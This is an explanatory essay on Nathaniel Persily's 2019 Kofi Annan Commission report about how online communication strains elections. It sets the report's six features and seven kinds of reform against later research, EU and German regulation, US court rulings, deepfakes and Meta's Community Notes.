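# Nathaniel Persily's 2019 report to the Kofi Annan Commission on elections and the internet

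## Why the report was written and how it frames the problem

*The Internet's Challenge to Democracy* is a 2019 report on how online communication strains elections and what could be done about it. Nathaniel Persily, an election law specialist at Stanford Law School, wrote it for the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age. The commission's twelve members, including Persily, were senior figures from politics, technology, academia and civil society. The PDF is dated February 2019, but Stanford Law School's entry gives March.

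The report has four parts. Persily begins with six features of online communication that trouble democracies: its speed, its reliance on virality (users spreading a message by forwarding it to one another), anonymity, homophily (people's tendency to associate with others like themselves), the monopoly power of a few firms, and the loss of national sovereignty over campaigns. He then asks who could act and sorts the possible reforms into seven kinds, from deleting posts to teaching digital literacy. He ends with four threats he saw coming, including deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings that look or sound real.

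Persily calls the report a "framing document". It surveys possible reforms and points out how they would limit free speech, but endorses no package. The commission launched on 14 January 2019, with a year of research and consultations ahead. Some of the report's endnotes cite web pages that Persily last visited on 30 October 2018, so he had much of the material before the launch.

### The commission and the author

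Former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced the commission in February 2018 in an article in The Japan Times. By then, Facebook had estimated that Russian content on its network reached 126 million Americans. Annan argued that if the most technologically advanced countries could not protect their elections, countries with less know-how would fare worse, and that the mere possibility of manipulation was already feeding conspiracy theories. He also doubted that national laws would be enough, because companies store and manage much of the data outside the countries trying to regulate them.

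Annan had convened an earlier commission on elections in 2012. Stephen Stedman, the Stanford political scientist who led that effort and became secretary-general of the new one, admitted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age* that the earlier commission said a lot about campaign finance and barriers to participation but did not anticipate the rise of social media. Persily guesses in the same piece that the new commission's members will disagree about the problem and the remedy. Annan died before the work began, as the Kofi Annan Commission's *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020) records. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, chaired the commission.

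Before the launch, the Kofi Annan Foundation set out three tasks for the commission in *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age*: to identify and frame the challenges that digital technology poses to elections, develop policies to meet them, and campaign for the results. Persily's report does the first and begins the second. It fits less well with the commission's aim of helping democracies in the global south in particular. Persily discusses Brazil, India and Mexico, but a large share of his examples come from the 2016 American presidential election.

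The report's framing reflects Persily's background. He had drawn electoral districts for American courts and directed research for a presidential commission on how the United States runs its elections. By the time of the report, he was also co-director of Social Science One, a project to give academics access to privacy-protected Facebook data. This role put him close to evidence that outside researchers lacked, but the project depended on Facebook's cooperation.

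Persily (2017) had already made much of the argument in "Can Democracy Survive the Internet?", a *Journal of Democracy* essay on Donald Trump's victory. He argued that parties and the established press had lost their hold on campaigns well before 2016, and that direct appeals from candidates, fake news and propaganda had filled the gap. He called virality, anonymity and weakened sovereignty "novel challenges" for American democracy, and also worried about echo chambers. The 2019 report adds separate headings for speed and monopoly and looks beyond the United States. Its largest addition is on remedies, which fill about half of the main text. The 2017 essay covered them in a short epilogue on what Google, Facebook and Twitter had changed since the election.

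### The argument: find what is new

The report opens by contrasting early hopes for the internet with later criticism of it. In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow promised a world where anyone could speak without fear of being forced into silence or conformity. Two years after the 2016 election, critics were blaming the internet for populism, polarization, hate speech and foreign meddling. For Persily, the difficulty is that these criticisms concern the same features people used to admire. An internet without editors or borders is open to dissidents but also to disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread on purpose.

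Early in the report, Persily gives a fair account of the standard reply to pessimists about the internet, which is that new media reflect a society's ills rather than create them. On this view, people also blamed the printing press and television for the upheavals of their day, usually without cause. Polarization was growing long before Facebook, and "fake news" and hate speech have existed as long as news and speech.

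Persily grants most of this, including that populism and the internet may have risen together without one causing the other, but he rejects the conclusion that there is nothing to study. He writes that it is a trap to treat the amount of dangerous speech as the problem, since every medium has carried plenty of it. The analyst's task is to isolate what the internet does that earlier media did not, and then to ask whether those features threaten elections, campaigns or the way voters decide.

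Newspapers have printed false stories just before votes for as long as there have been elections, so we learn little about the internet by counting the false stories online. With the internet, an author no longer needs an editor's permission to reach a national audience, and a correction arrives late and may never spread through the same channels as the false story. If the problem is framed this way, a remedy could address how fast stories spread or the channels they spread through, and need not involve anyone ruling on truth.

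Annan had used the same history for a different purpose. He argued in The Japan Times that because the press, radio and television all came under regulation in time, social media should submit to the same rules of transparency, accountability and taxation. Persily's approach makes that argument harder to accept as it stands, because if the internet differs from television in the ways he lists, rules built for a handful of licensed broadcasters will miss much of the problem.

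The argument is weakest on the size of the harm, because showing that a feature is new and could do harm does not show how much harm it has done. Persily knew this from his earlier essay, which reported a calculation by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow that a single fake article would have needed to be as persuasive as 36 television advertisements for fake news to have changed the 2016 result. They also found that people were about as likely to report having seen and believed a fake headline that had actually circulated as one invented for the survey, roughly 8 percent in each case. Persily answered that false stories can do damage without persuading anybody, by making voters cynical enough to stay at home or by obscuring accurate reporting. That may well be right, but it is much harder to test than a claim about changed votes.

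### Who could act

Persily thinks reform could come from governments, platforms, and civil society, in which he includes ordinary users. A platform here is a company whose service carries and ranks other people's speech, such as Facebook, YouTube or Google Search. Ideally all three groups would work together, but each faces its own obstacles, and almost any intervention restricts or rearranges political speech.

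Governments can make binding rules and punish those who break them. But a state that tried to judge dangerous posts in near real time would need the kind of surveillance that authoritarian regimes run, so democratic governments tend to hand the job to the internet companies. Persily sharply criticizes politicians who do this, saying they avoid the hard decisions while staying free to complain afterwards that the companies were biased or too lax. He thinks international agreements offer little help. Some scholars want the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, to guide the companies' rules on speech, but he doubts that its wording is precise enough to settle when Facebook should rank a misleading post lower in the feed.

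Platforms can act faster and go further than governments. Their rules on nudity, harassment and hate speech are already much stricter than most national laws require, and Persily thinks American courts would strike down almost all of them if Congress passed them as statutes. In countries with weak campaign law, a platform's terms of service may be the only effective election rules.

A company's options depend on its product, though. Google can delete a video from YouTube, but it can only change where its search engine ranks somebody else's website. Facebook and Twitter can remove a post or show it to fewer people. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so the company may not know that a rumour is spreading. Any law aimed at "the platforms" therefore has to say which ones, and a loose definition would cover start-ups and small forums as well as the largest companies.

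Persily considers a shared industry body as one possible answer and discusses several precedents, including the American film industry's association and the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. The large platforms already share information about terrorist recruitment and child endangerment. Political speech is harder because a group of American companies would be setting the rules of debate for the whole world. If the group worked in partnership with the US government, other governments would feel excluded, but Persily doesn't see how a hundred separate national partnerships would work either.

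Persily's 2017 essay raised a blunter objection, which the report covers more briefly. Internet platforms make money by giving users what they find relevant and engaging. Users often find false or outrageous material more engaging than sober news, so a company that tried to fix this would be working against its own product.

Consumers can shame and boycott companies, although campaigns to delete accounts have achieved little, partly because people have come to need their accounts. Employees have a surprising amount of leverage. Google staff, for example, publicised the company's plans for a censored search engine in China. Users can also install tools that flag likely bots (accounts that post or forward messages automatically) or show the political slant of their feeds.

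Users themselves forward fake news. Persily cites a Pew Research Center poll in which about a quarter of Americans admitted to having done so. The figure doesn't measure how often they did it, so it can't show how much of the problem would go away if they stopped. His larger argument, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that governments and platforms act on the supply of bad content, but as long as people want it, it will move from service to service until it reaches them, ending up on encrypted apps where nobody can remove it. He concedes that sudden changes in mass behaviour seldom happen, which makes users the least dependable of his three agents, though on encrypted services they are nearly the only one.

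### Three models of government regulation

Persily borrows a comparison from the historian Timothy Garton Ash, in which China, the United States and Europe offer competing models and other governments that want to regulate are choosing among them.

China's model is the "walled garden". The state censors and punishes online speech, bans Google and Facebook, and has about a million people monitoring and steering discussion. Persily takes the model's appeal seriously because Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba have flourished under it. Governments that feel helpless against American firms may also admire the control, even if they don't much like censorship.

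The United States is at the other end because of two separate rules. The First Amendment limits what the government may forbid, and the Supreme Court reads it to protect most hate speech and much else that other democracies ban. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms, in most situations, from liability for what their users post. Many people credit it with the rapid growth of Google and Facebook, which could run lean operations without employing many moderators to check for unlawful posts. The statute also shields good-faith decisions to take material down, so American platforms can moderate heavily and keep their protection. Persily is therefore a little too narrow when he describes the immunity as covering speech over which a platform exercises no editorial control.

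Europe puts more of the liability on the company. Persily's main example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took effect on 1 October 2017. The act, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), applied to profit-making services on which users share content of any kind, and exempted sites that publish their own journalism. A platform that left illegal speech up after someone reported it risked a fine of up to 50 million euros.

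NetzDG required companies to apply existing German law, including the law on defamation and the ban on Holocaust denial, and did not define any new category of forbidden speech. Annan's article had loosely described it as a law against hate speech and "fake news", but it covered a false story only if the story was already illegal on some other ground. Persily calls the arrangement "forced self-regulation". His categories overlap here in practice, because the government makes the rule and the platform judges whether content breaks it. Other governments, including Russia's, copied this approach, and a regime with harsher speech laws can use it to enforce those laws. Persily expects that as online speech reforms in general become popular, more authoritarian governments will push for more extreme versions.

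### The European and American rules in 2026

When Persily wrote, no EU-wide regulation of hate speech or disinformation existed, though he thought one might be coming. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, and it has covered online platforms of all sizes since 17 February 2024. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal content, act on the reports and explain their decisions. The largest must also assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections. Like NetzDG, the act relies on other laws to define what is illegal.

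It also led the German parliament to pass a law in March 2024 that fit the new system and repealed parts of NetzDG (Ukrow, 2024, *Bundestag adopts Digital Services Law and strengthens media regulators' powers*). The current text, in Lexmea's *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, no longer contains the duties to handle complaints and report on them. It still covers matters such as scope, fines and the requirement to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal papers.

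The European Commission now oversees the very large platforms, while Germany's Federal Network Agency coordinates enforcement within Germany, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Penalties can also be much higher. CMS's *DSA News Hub* puts the maximum at 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, which exceeds NetzDG's maximum of 50 million euros for any company with turnover above about 833 million euros.

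Not everyone in Germany welcomed the replacement of NetzDG. According to a Bundestag paper, the federal government had judged that the law's approach had broadly proved itself, since companies had reworked their complaint procedures and were checking most reports quickly. That judgment relied on the companies' own transparency reports. In *Kampf gegen Hass und Hetze* (2024), the Bavarian government warned of gaps in protection once the law lapsed. HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse, expected gains for users in countries that had had no such law and setbacks for Germans in its statement *Mixed feelings* (2024). Both predictions date from the weeks around the changeover, before anyone had seen the new system at work.

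American law has changed less. Section 230 was still in force at the start of 2026, after years of proposals in Congress to repeal or narrow it. The First Amendment has, if anything, become a bigger obstacle to European-style regulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed. The clearest step towards the European approach is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty to remove material on notice resembles the one in NetzDG but covers only a narrow class of material.

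## Six features that strain elections and four threats the report foresaw

### Velocity and virality

Persily regards the speed of online communication as mostly a benefit because people find out sooner about things that affect their health or money, and he doubts that many would give this up. Elections are a special case because they take place at a known time and their results are final. Someone who wants to mislead voters can plan months ahead to spread a false story in the last few days of a campaign, when there is too little time to rebut it.

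Virality adds to the problem. When editors chose stories, they considered what the public needed to know as well as what they guessed would be popular. Online, a story's popularity determines whether the next reader sees it. Persily concedes that this is in one sense more democratic, since readers in effect vote on the news, and that the old editors had their own biases. But people tend to forward what angers or surprises them, so candidates who want an audience have good reason to provoke outrage.

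His main evidence on speed is a Twitter study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They traced about 126,000 cascades (an original tweet and its retweets) from 2006 to 2017, all containing claims that six fact-checking organisations had ruled on. The truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people, and false political news spread further than any other kind of false news. Users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false story than a true story, even after the researchers controlled for differences between the accounts that posted them.

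Persily writes that false claims moved at "about ten times the speed" of true ones, which is not quite what the study found. The figure concerns depth, the number of successive retweets between a user and the original tweet. Falsehood reached a depth of 19 nearly ten times faster than the truth reached a depth of 10. To reach the same depth of 10, falsehood was twenty times faster. The sixfold figure suits Persily's argument better, because neither of these numbers measures how quickly a story finds an audience.

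Depth is also hard to measure. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster, so researchers had to infer who had passed a story to whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under different assumptions and got very different chains. For cascades of more than about 100 users, the similarity between reconstructions was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical. They didn't retest the gap between true and false stories. Their criticism doesn't affect the sixfold figure, because counting users doesn't require knowing who passed the story to whom.

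Juul and Ugander, in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), compared true and false cascades of the same size and found that nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. False stories seem to spread in much the same way as true ones. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), they explain that false news is simply more infectious, for reasons still unclear.

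Later results from other settings are mixed. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found a similar gap in Chile, where false content on Twitter took two hours to engage 3,000 users and true content took six. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examined about a billion posts that American users reshared around the 2020 presidential election. It found that misinformation spread more slowly than other content, through long chains of sharing among a small number of active users. Facebook was moderating aggressively for part of that time, which explains some of the difference.

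These studies compare unrelated stories, so none of them tests whether a correction fails to catch up with a lie, which is the step Persily's argument needs most. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (2021), calculated that false rumours on Twitter kept circulating for about 150 hours on average, against 72 for true ones. That gives a correction several days to work, but not when the rumour starts the day before the vote.

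Even removing virality did not detectably change users' political attitudes in the one large experiment that tried it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), took all reshared posts out of the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events.

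### Anonymity and encrypted messaging

Persily acknowledges that anonymous speech has an honourable history. *The Federalist Papers* appeared under a pseudonym, American civil rights groups needed to keep their membership secret, and dissidents under authoritarian governments can organise online only if the state can't identify them. On the internet, however, an anonymous speaker can address the whole world without the fear of embarrassment or retaliation that restrains people face to face. Voters can't consider the source when judging a message, and regulators can't find the sender. Anonymous threats can also frighten journalists out of reporting what voters need to know.

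Anonymity can also hide that a speaker isn't human. Persily writes that bots make up over ten percent of American Twitter accounts. The 2017 paper he cites, by Onur Varol and colleagues, estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active accounts were bots. Bots forward and like messages in bulk, faking the popularity that ranking algorithms reward. Yet Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so human choices must account for the difference in how they spread. This weakens the case that bots are to blame for the success of false stories in particular, though they can still make a candidate or cause look more popular than it is.

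Persily's first forecast was that anonymity and virality would become harder to deal with as people moved to encrypted messaging. Encryption makes a rumour's origin harder to trace. WhatsApp already had more than 1.5 billion monthly users, and reporters had described people using it to spread false rumours in the Brazilian and Mexican elections. India's government blamed a series of lynchings on rumours spread through the service.

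Persily noted that WhatsApp was trying to shrink its groups, but in 2022 it raised the limit from 256 members to 1,024. The harm remains hard to measure, but Tiago Ventura and colleagues studied it in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* by asking Brazilian users to stop opening images and videos on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 election. The users saw fewer false rumours, but they became no better at judging which rumours were true, and no less polarized.

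### Homophily and targeted messages

Persily is more sceptical about homophily than about his other five features. He points out that the usual worry about echo chambers contains two conflicting complaints. One is that people no longer meet opposing views, and the other is that they no longer share a source of facts, as Americans did when a third of them watched Walter Cronkite's news broadcast each evening. The old newsrooms left many people out, and being able to find like-minded company anywhere in the world is among the internet's great benefits.

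Persily gives three reasons to doubt that most people live in echo chambers. Facebook says news makes up only about 4 percent of the average feed. Former classmates and distant relatives share views that people wouldn't hear from their neighbours. And mainstream sources remain far more popular than extreme ones. He worries more about the minority who seek out extreme groups, where members compete to be the most outrageous and nobody objects. One believer in a conspiracy theory that grew in such forums opened fire in a Washington pizza restaurant.

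Facebook's owner, Meta, later worked with outside academics to examine what people saw during the 2020 election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. News made up 6.7 percent of what the median user saw. Persily was right that news is a small part of the feed, but relatives who post extreme material, like the crazy uncle he describes, add less variety than he supposed.

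The researchers then reduced like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,377 volunteers, from September to December 2020. They found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of opinion, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, had people deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effect on polarization was close to zero.

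These results count against a large, quick effect. But removing something after years of exposure may not undo what it did, and there is now evidence of this from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, but people who switched it off didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. Neither switch affected polarization, so the strong echo chamber claim still lacks support. However, experiments that only turn features off are weaker evidence than they seemed.

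Microtargeting uses personal data to choose small groups and send them different political messages. Persily treats it as the supply side of homophily. A campaign can give Facebook a list of email addresses, and Facebook will show advertisements to those people and to a "lookalike" audience of similar people. Commentators admired Barack Obama's campaigns for this kind of work, but opinion changed with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that promised to tailor messages to people's personalities. It obtained Facebook data from a Cambridge researcher and later worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

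Persily reports that few observers think the firm succeeded. He points instead to Facebook's ordinary tools, which the Trump campaign used to send discouraging messages to Hillary Clinton's potential supporters. Later work supports his doubts about the value of personal data. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the individual reader did not make them more persuasive.

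### Monopoly and the single answer

Persily acknowledges that people have never had so many sources of news, and that Google and Facebook offer their products for free. This makes competition law awkward to apply to the companies, since it is usually used against high prices. But the two companies dominate advertising. They had taken about 73 percent of new advertising money in recent years, and local newspapers had lost income as a result.

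Persily is most concerned, though, about the power to rank content. A search engine has to put some results at the top and others where nobody will see them. If a government separated YouTube from Google, or Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, the search engine and the news feed would still rank content as before. His argument doesn't require deliberate bias, and he says Trump's accusation that Google rigged its results against conservative media was erroneous. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports his view that ranking matters. It also suggests that a platform can influence opinion through ranking without being a monopoly, since X is much smaller than Facebook.

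American courts have since been reluctant to break the companies up. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Sharing data addresses the source of Google's power more directly than a sale would, because it could help rivals offer a different ranking. Another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled against Google in April 2025 over its advertising technology.

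Meta won its case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg rejected an attempt by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that Meta had no monopoly because it faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. In January 2026, the FTC appealed that ruling and Google appealed its own defeat. Persily's description of Facebook's position as "unrivaled" is now less accurate than his point about ranking.

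He expected that power to grow as people turned to voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Home, which give a single answer instead of a search engine's list of links. He was right that single answers would spread but mostly wrong about the device, since chatbots have become more important than voice assistants. Google now also puts AI-written answers above many of its own search results.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that chatbots beat debate champions at changing minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Persily was worried about a bias in the answers that users wouldn't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) came closer to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people,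 a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

That is fairly reassuring, although a one-point effect could decide a close election if a widely used chatbot had it on a whole electorate. The experiment also concerned arguments about policy, but a wrong answer about when or where to vote could do harm without changing anyone's opinion.

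### Sovereignty and interference for hire

Persily wants to keep the cross-border communities that were part of the internet's original promise, but he thinks a democracy needs some control over who influences its voters. The internet weakens that control in two ways. First, foreign agents can pose as local citizens without leaving their offices, as Russian operatives did in 2016, or spread propaganda openly through state outlets such as RT. Second, the platforms that carry much of the world's political debate are American companies, whose rules may clash with other countries' traditions of free speech.

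Showing that a foreign campaign exists is easier than showing that it works. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Still, suspicion of a campaign can be enough to overturn an election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential vote after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu.

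Persily predicted that election interference would become an industry, with private firms selling bots, trolls and the kinds of operations that only intelligence services used to run. That market exists. In February 2023, a consortium of journalists led by Forbidden Stories published undercover recordings of an Israeli group called Team Jorge. Its leader, Tal Hanan, told reporters posing as clients that the group had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, as Cambridge Analytica's history suggests, so his claim is poor evidence that the services work. But the case illustrates Persily's point that foreign and domestic campaigning are becoming hard to distinguish, because a local politician can hire a foreign contractor.

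### Deepfakes

In 2019, a convincing deepfake took a lot of time to make, and Persily thought ordinary editing was the greater danger for the moment. His example was a clip, shared by the White House press secretary, that someone had sped up to make a CNN reporter look violent. But he reported that experts expected real and artificial video to become impossible to tell apart in "the next five years or so", or by about 2024.

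That was about right for ordinary viewers. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people judged correctly about 56 percent of the time overall and 57 percent for video, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many of the fakes in those experiments came from software that is now outdated, so people may well do worse with current ones.

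By the 2026 midterms, AI-made video had become a normal part of American campaigning. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) reported that spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies at most about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90 percent of the ads. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026) described uses from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which didn't disclose it. These counts leave out fakes that anonymous accounts spread for free, and spending on an ad doesn't show that it changed any votes.

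Persily was more afraid that people would stop believing real footage than that they would believe fakes. Trump had already suggested that the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, was fake. The recording and the other people on it made his claim easy to refute, but Persily thought such denials would work better once fakes were common. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). They found that a politician could win back some support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation if people had read about it, but that the denial mostly failed if they had seen it on video.

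The three researchers ran their experiments before good video generators were widely available, so video may since have lost some of that protection. In September 2025 Trump said a clip of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although a White House official had already said it showed maintenance work. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

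## Seven kinds of reform and what the report says of each

Persily sorts possible reforms into seven kinds, all with names beginning with D: deletion, demotion, disclosure, delay, dilution (which he pairs with diversion), deterrence and digital literacy. He warns that nearly all of them regulate speech, because someone has to judge a message dangerous before preventing, removing, altering or punishing it.

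He also warns that authoritarian governments could reuse the software. A machine-learning filter learns from examples that people have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable, so a government could turn a filter for terrorist propaganda into one for criticism of its president, mainly by supplying different examples. Large language models have made this easier, because an operator can now describe the forbidden category in words. The risk is greatest for deletion and demotion, which depend on finding particular messages among billions, and smallest for digital literacy.

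### Deletion

Deletion means removing a post or closing an account. Every country bans some speech, such as threats and fraud, but anonymity and weakened sovereignty make those bans hard to enforce online. Platforms' own rules usually ban more speech than the law does. YouTube, for example, prohibited inciting hatred against people on grounds that included age and veteran status. Persily considers that rule far too broad for an American statute.

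Persily sees nothing wrong with a private website having strict rules, since a partisan site couldn't exist if it had to be neutral. But Facebook and YouTube are arguably the modern public square, and political bias in what they remove would distort what citizens hear. He thinks this gives them some of the responsibilities of a state, but admits it is far from clear which ones.

Platforms are also only one of twelve layers of the internet at which someone can block content. The others include web hosts, domain name registrars, internet providers, browsers and search engines. Cloudflare, which helps websites load quickly and protects them from attack, handled about 10 percent of internet requests. When it dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in August 2017, the site was effectively inaccessible for a while. Blocking at these layers is cruder than deletion by a platform. YouTube can remove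 one video, but a domain name registrar can only disable the whole site. Authoritarian governments already use these layers to block content.

### Demotion

Demotion means ranking a post lower so that fewer people see it, without removing it. It works against virality, and it uses the ranking power that worries Persily most. He qualifies the comparison of platforms to a public square because platforms decide which speaker each person hears first.

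Persily's main example is Facebook's treatment of stories that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook began working with five American news and fact-checking organisations in December 2016, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It used a proprietary process to select stories and listed them on a private dashboard for the partners to check. It then demoted the stories they rated false, which Persily says reduced their reach by 80 percent.

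That overstates what Facebook claimed. In his source, *Hard Questions* (Lyons 2018), Facebook product manager Tessa Lyons wrote that demotion cut *future* views by more than 80 percent on average. If a story has already had 70 percent of the views it would ever get when the fact-checkers reach it, cutting the remaining 30 percent by 80 percent removes only 24 percent of the total. Lyons also didn't explain how Facebook estimated the views a story would otherwise have had.

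Outsiders couldn't check either, because platforms keep their ranking rules secret. Persily accepts some secrecy, since people who know the rules can game them, and he observes that secrecy makes demotion "less notorious" than deletion. But it also leaves an author whose post reaches nobody unable to tell whether the platform demoted it or people weren't interested. In 2021 Facebook published some of its rules. Nieman Lab noted that Facebook demoted news links without a clear byline, and that it demoted stories users had disputed while fact-checkers reviewed them.

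American governments have little room to control these choices after *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court's majority treated ranking as protected expression. The case concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and the Court sent both challenges back to the lower courts. The majority did not decide how much protection a feed has if its algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. So demoting a story because it is false looks protected, but the pure popularity ranking that worries Persily more might get less protection.

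### Disclosure

Persily proposes disclosure as a response to anonymity and to the loss of cues about a story's credibility. A shopper who sees a conspiracy story in a supermarket tabloid knows how seriously to take it. On Facebook, the same story appears in the same format as a friend's photograph or a New York Times editorial. Labels can restore some of these cues.

The report's case study is the red "disputed" flag that Facebook put on false stories and withdrew in December 2017. Persily says Facebook learned that the flag increased engagement with those stories. The announcement he cites, Lyons's *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* (2017), doesn't say that. Lyons wrote that, according to academic research, a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench" beliefs, and that people shared a false story less when Facebook showed related articles beside it instead. Engadget's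 *Facebook swaps fake article flags for fact-checked links* (2017) added that the switch didn't change how many people clicked on the story. These findings suggest that the flag worked less well than its replacement, but they don't show that it did worse than no label.

Labels worked better in later experiments than Persily expected. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work—Even With Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans. Some participants saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines and others saw none. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.6 percent. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 percent.

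Persily's claim that little evidence supports labelling is therefore out of date, although saying in a survey that you would share a headline is different from sharing it. The effect may also fade, since *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings helped briefly but partisan bias returned with time. Facebook's flag may also have been poorly worded, since *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that "disputed" works less well than "rated false".

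Another of his objections has held up better. He worried that flagging some false stories would make readers trust the unflagged ones more, and *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments that found this "implied truth effect". Fact-checkers can't review everything, so some false stories will always benefit from it.

Labels can also identify who or what is speaking. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The duty to disclose falls on the operator, not the platform, which makes the law hard to enforce against the anonymous foreign operators Persily worried about.

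Newer rules cover AI-made content. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and anyone publishing a deepfake must generally disclose it. The act also requires AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect it, though the EU gave existing systems extra time to comply. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025. The hidden mark identifies the service that produced the content, so it could help the state trace a dissident's video as well as a fraudster's. Labels can also hurt honest publishers. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with that label even when they were true.

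### Meta's replacement for fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. *Community Notes* (2025) describes the "bridging" algorithm, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A note doesn't lower a post's ranking, so the change ended the demotion of false stories for Americans as well as the fact-checkers' labels.

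Notes do seem to work on the posts that get them. In internal tests at Twitter, people who saw one were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost a misleading tweet, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that people also trust a note more than a bare flag because it explains what is wrong. Notes answer part of Persily's complaint about disclosure, since readers can see the explanation without clicking on anything.

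The problem with community notes is that few posts get one. On X, only about 11.5 percent of proposed notes are published. Mündges (2026) calculated in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026 Meta had 1.4 million contributors but only about 50,000 published notes, or 0.036 per contributor. Meta said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note that July, but this figure doesn't show how many false posts had none. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that on Instagram, notes covered just 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

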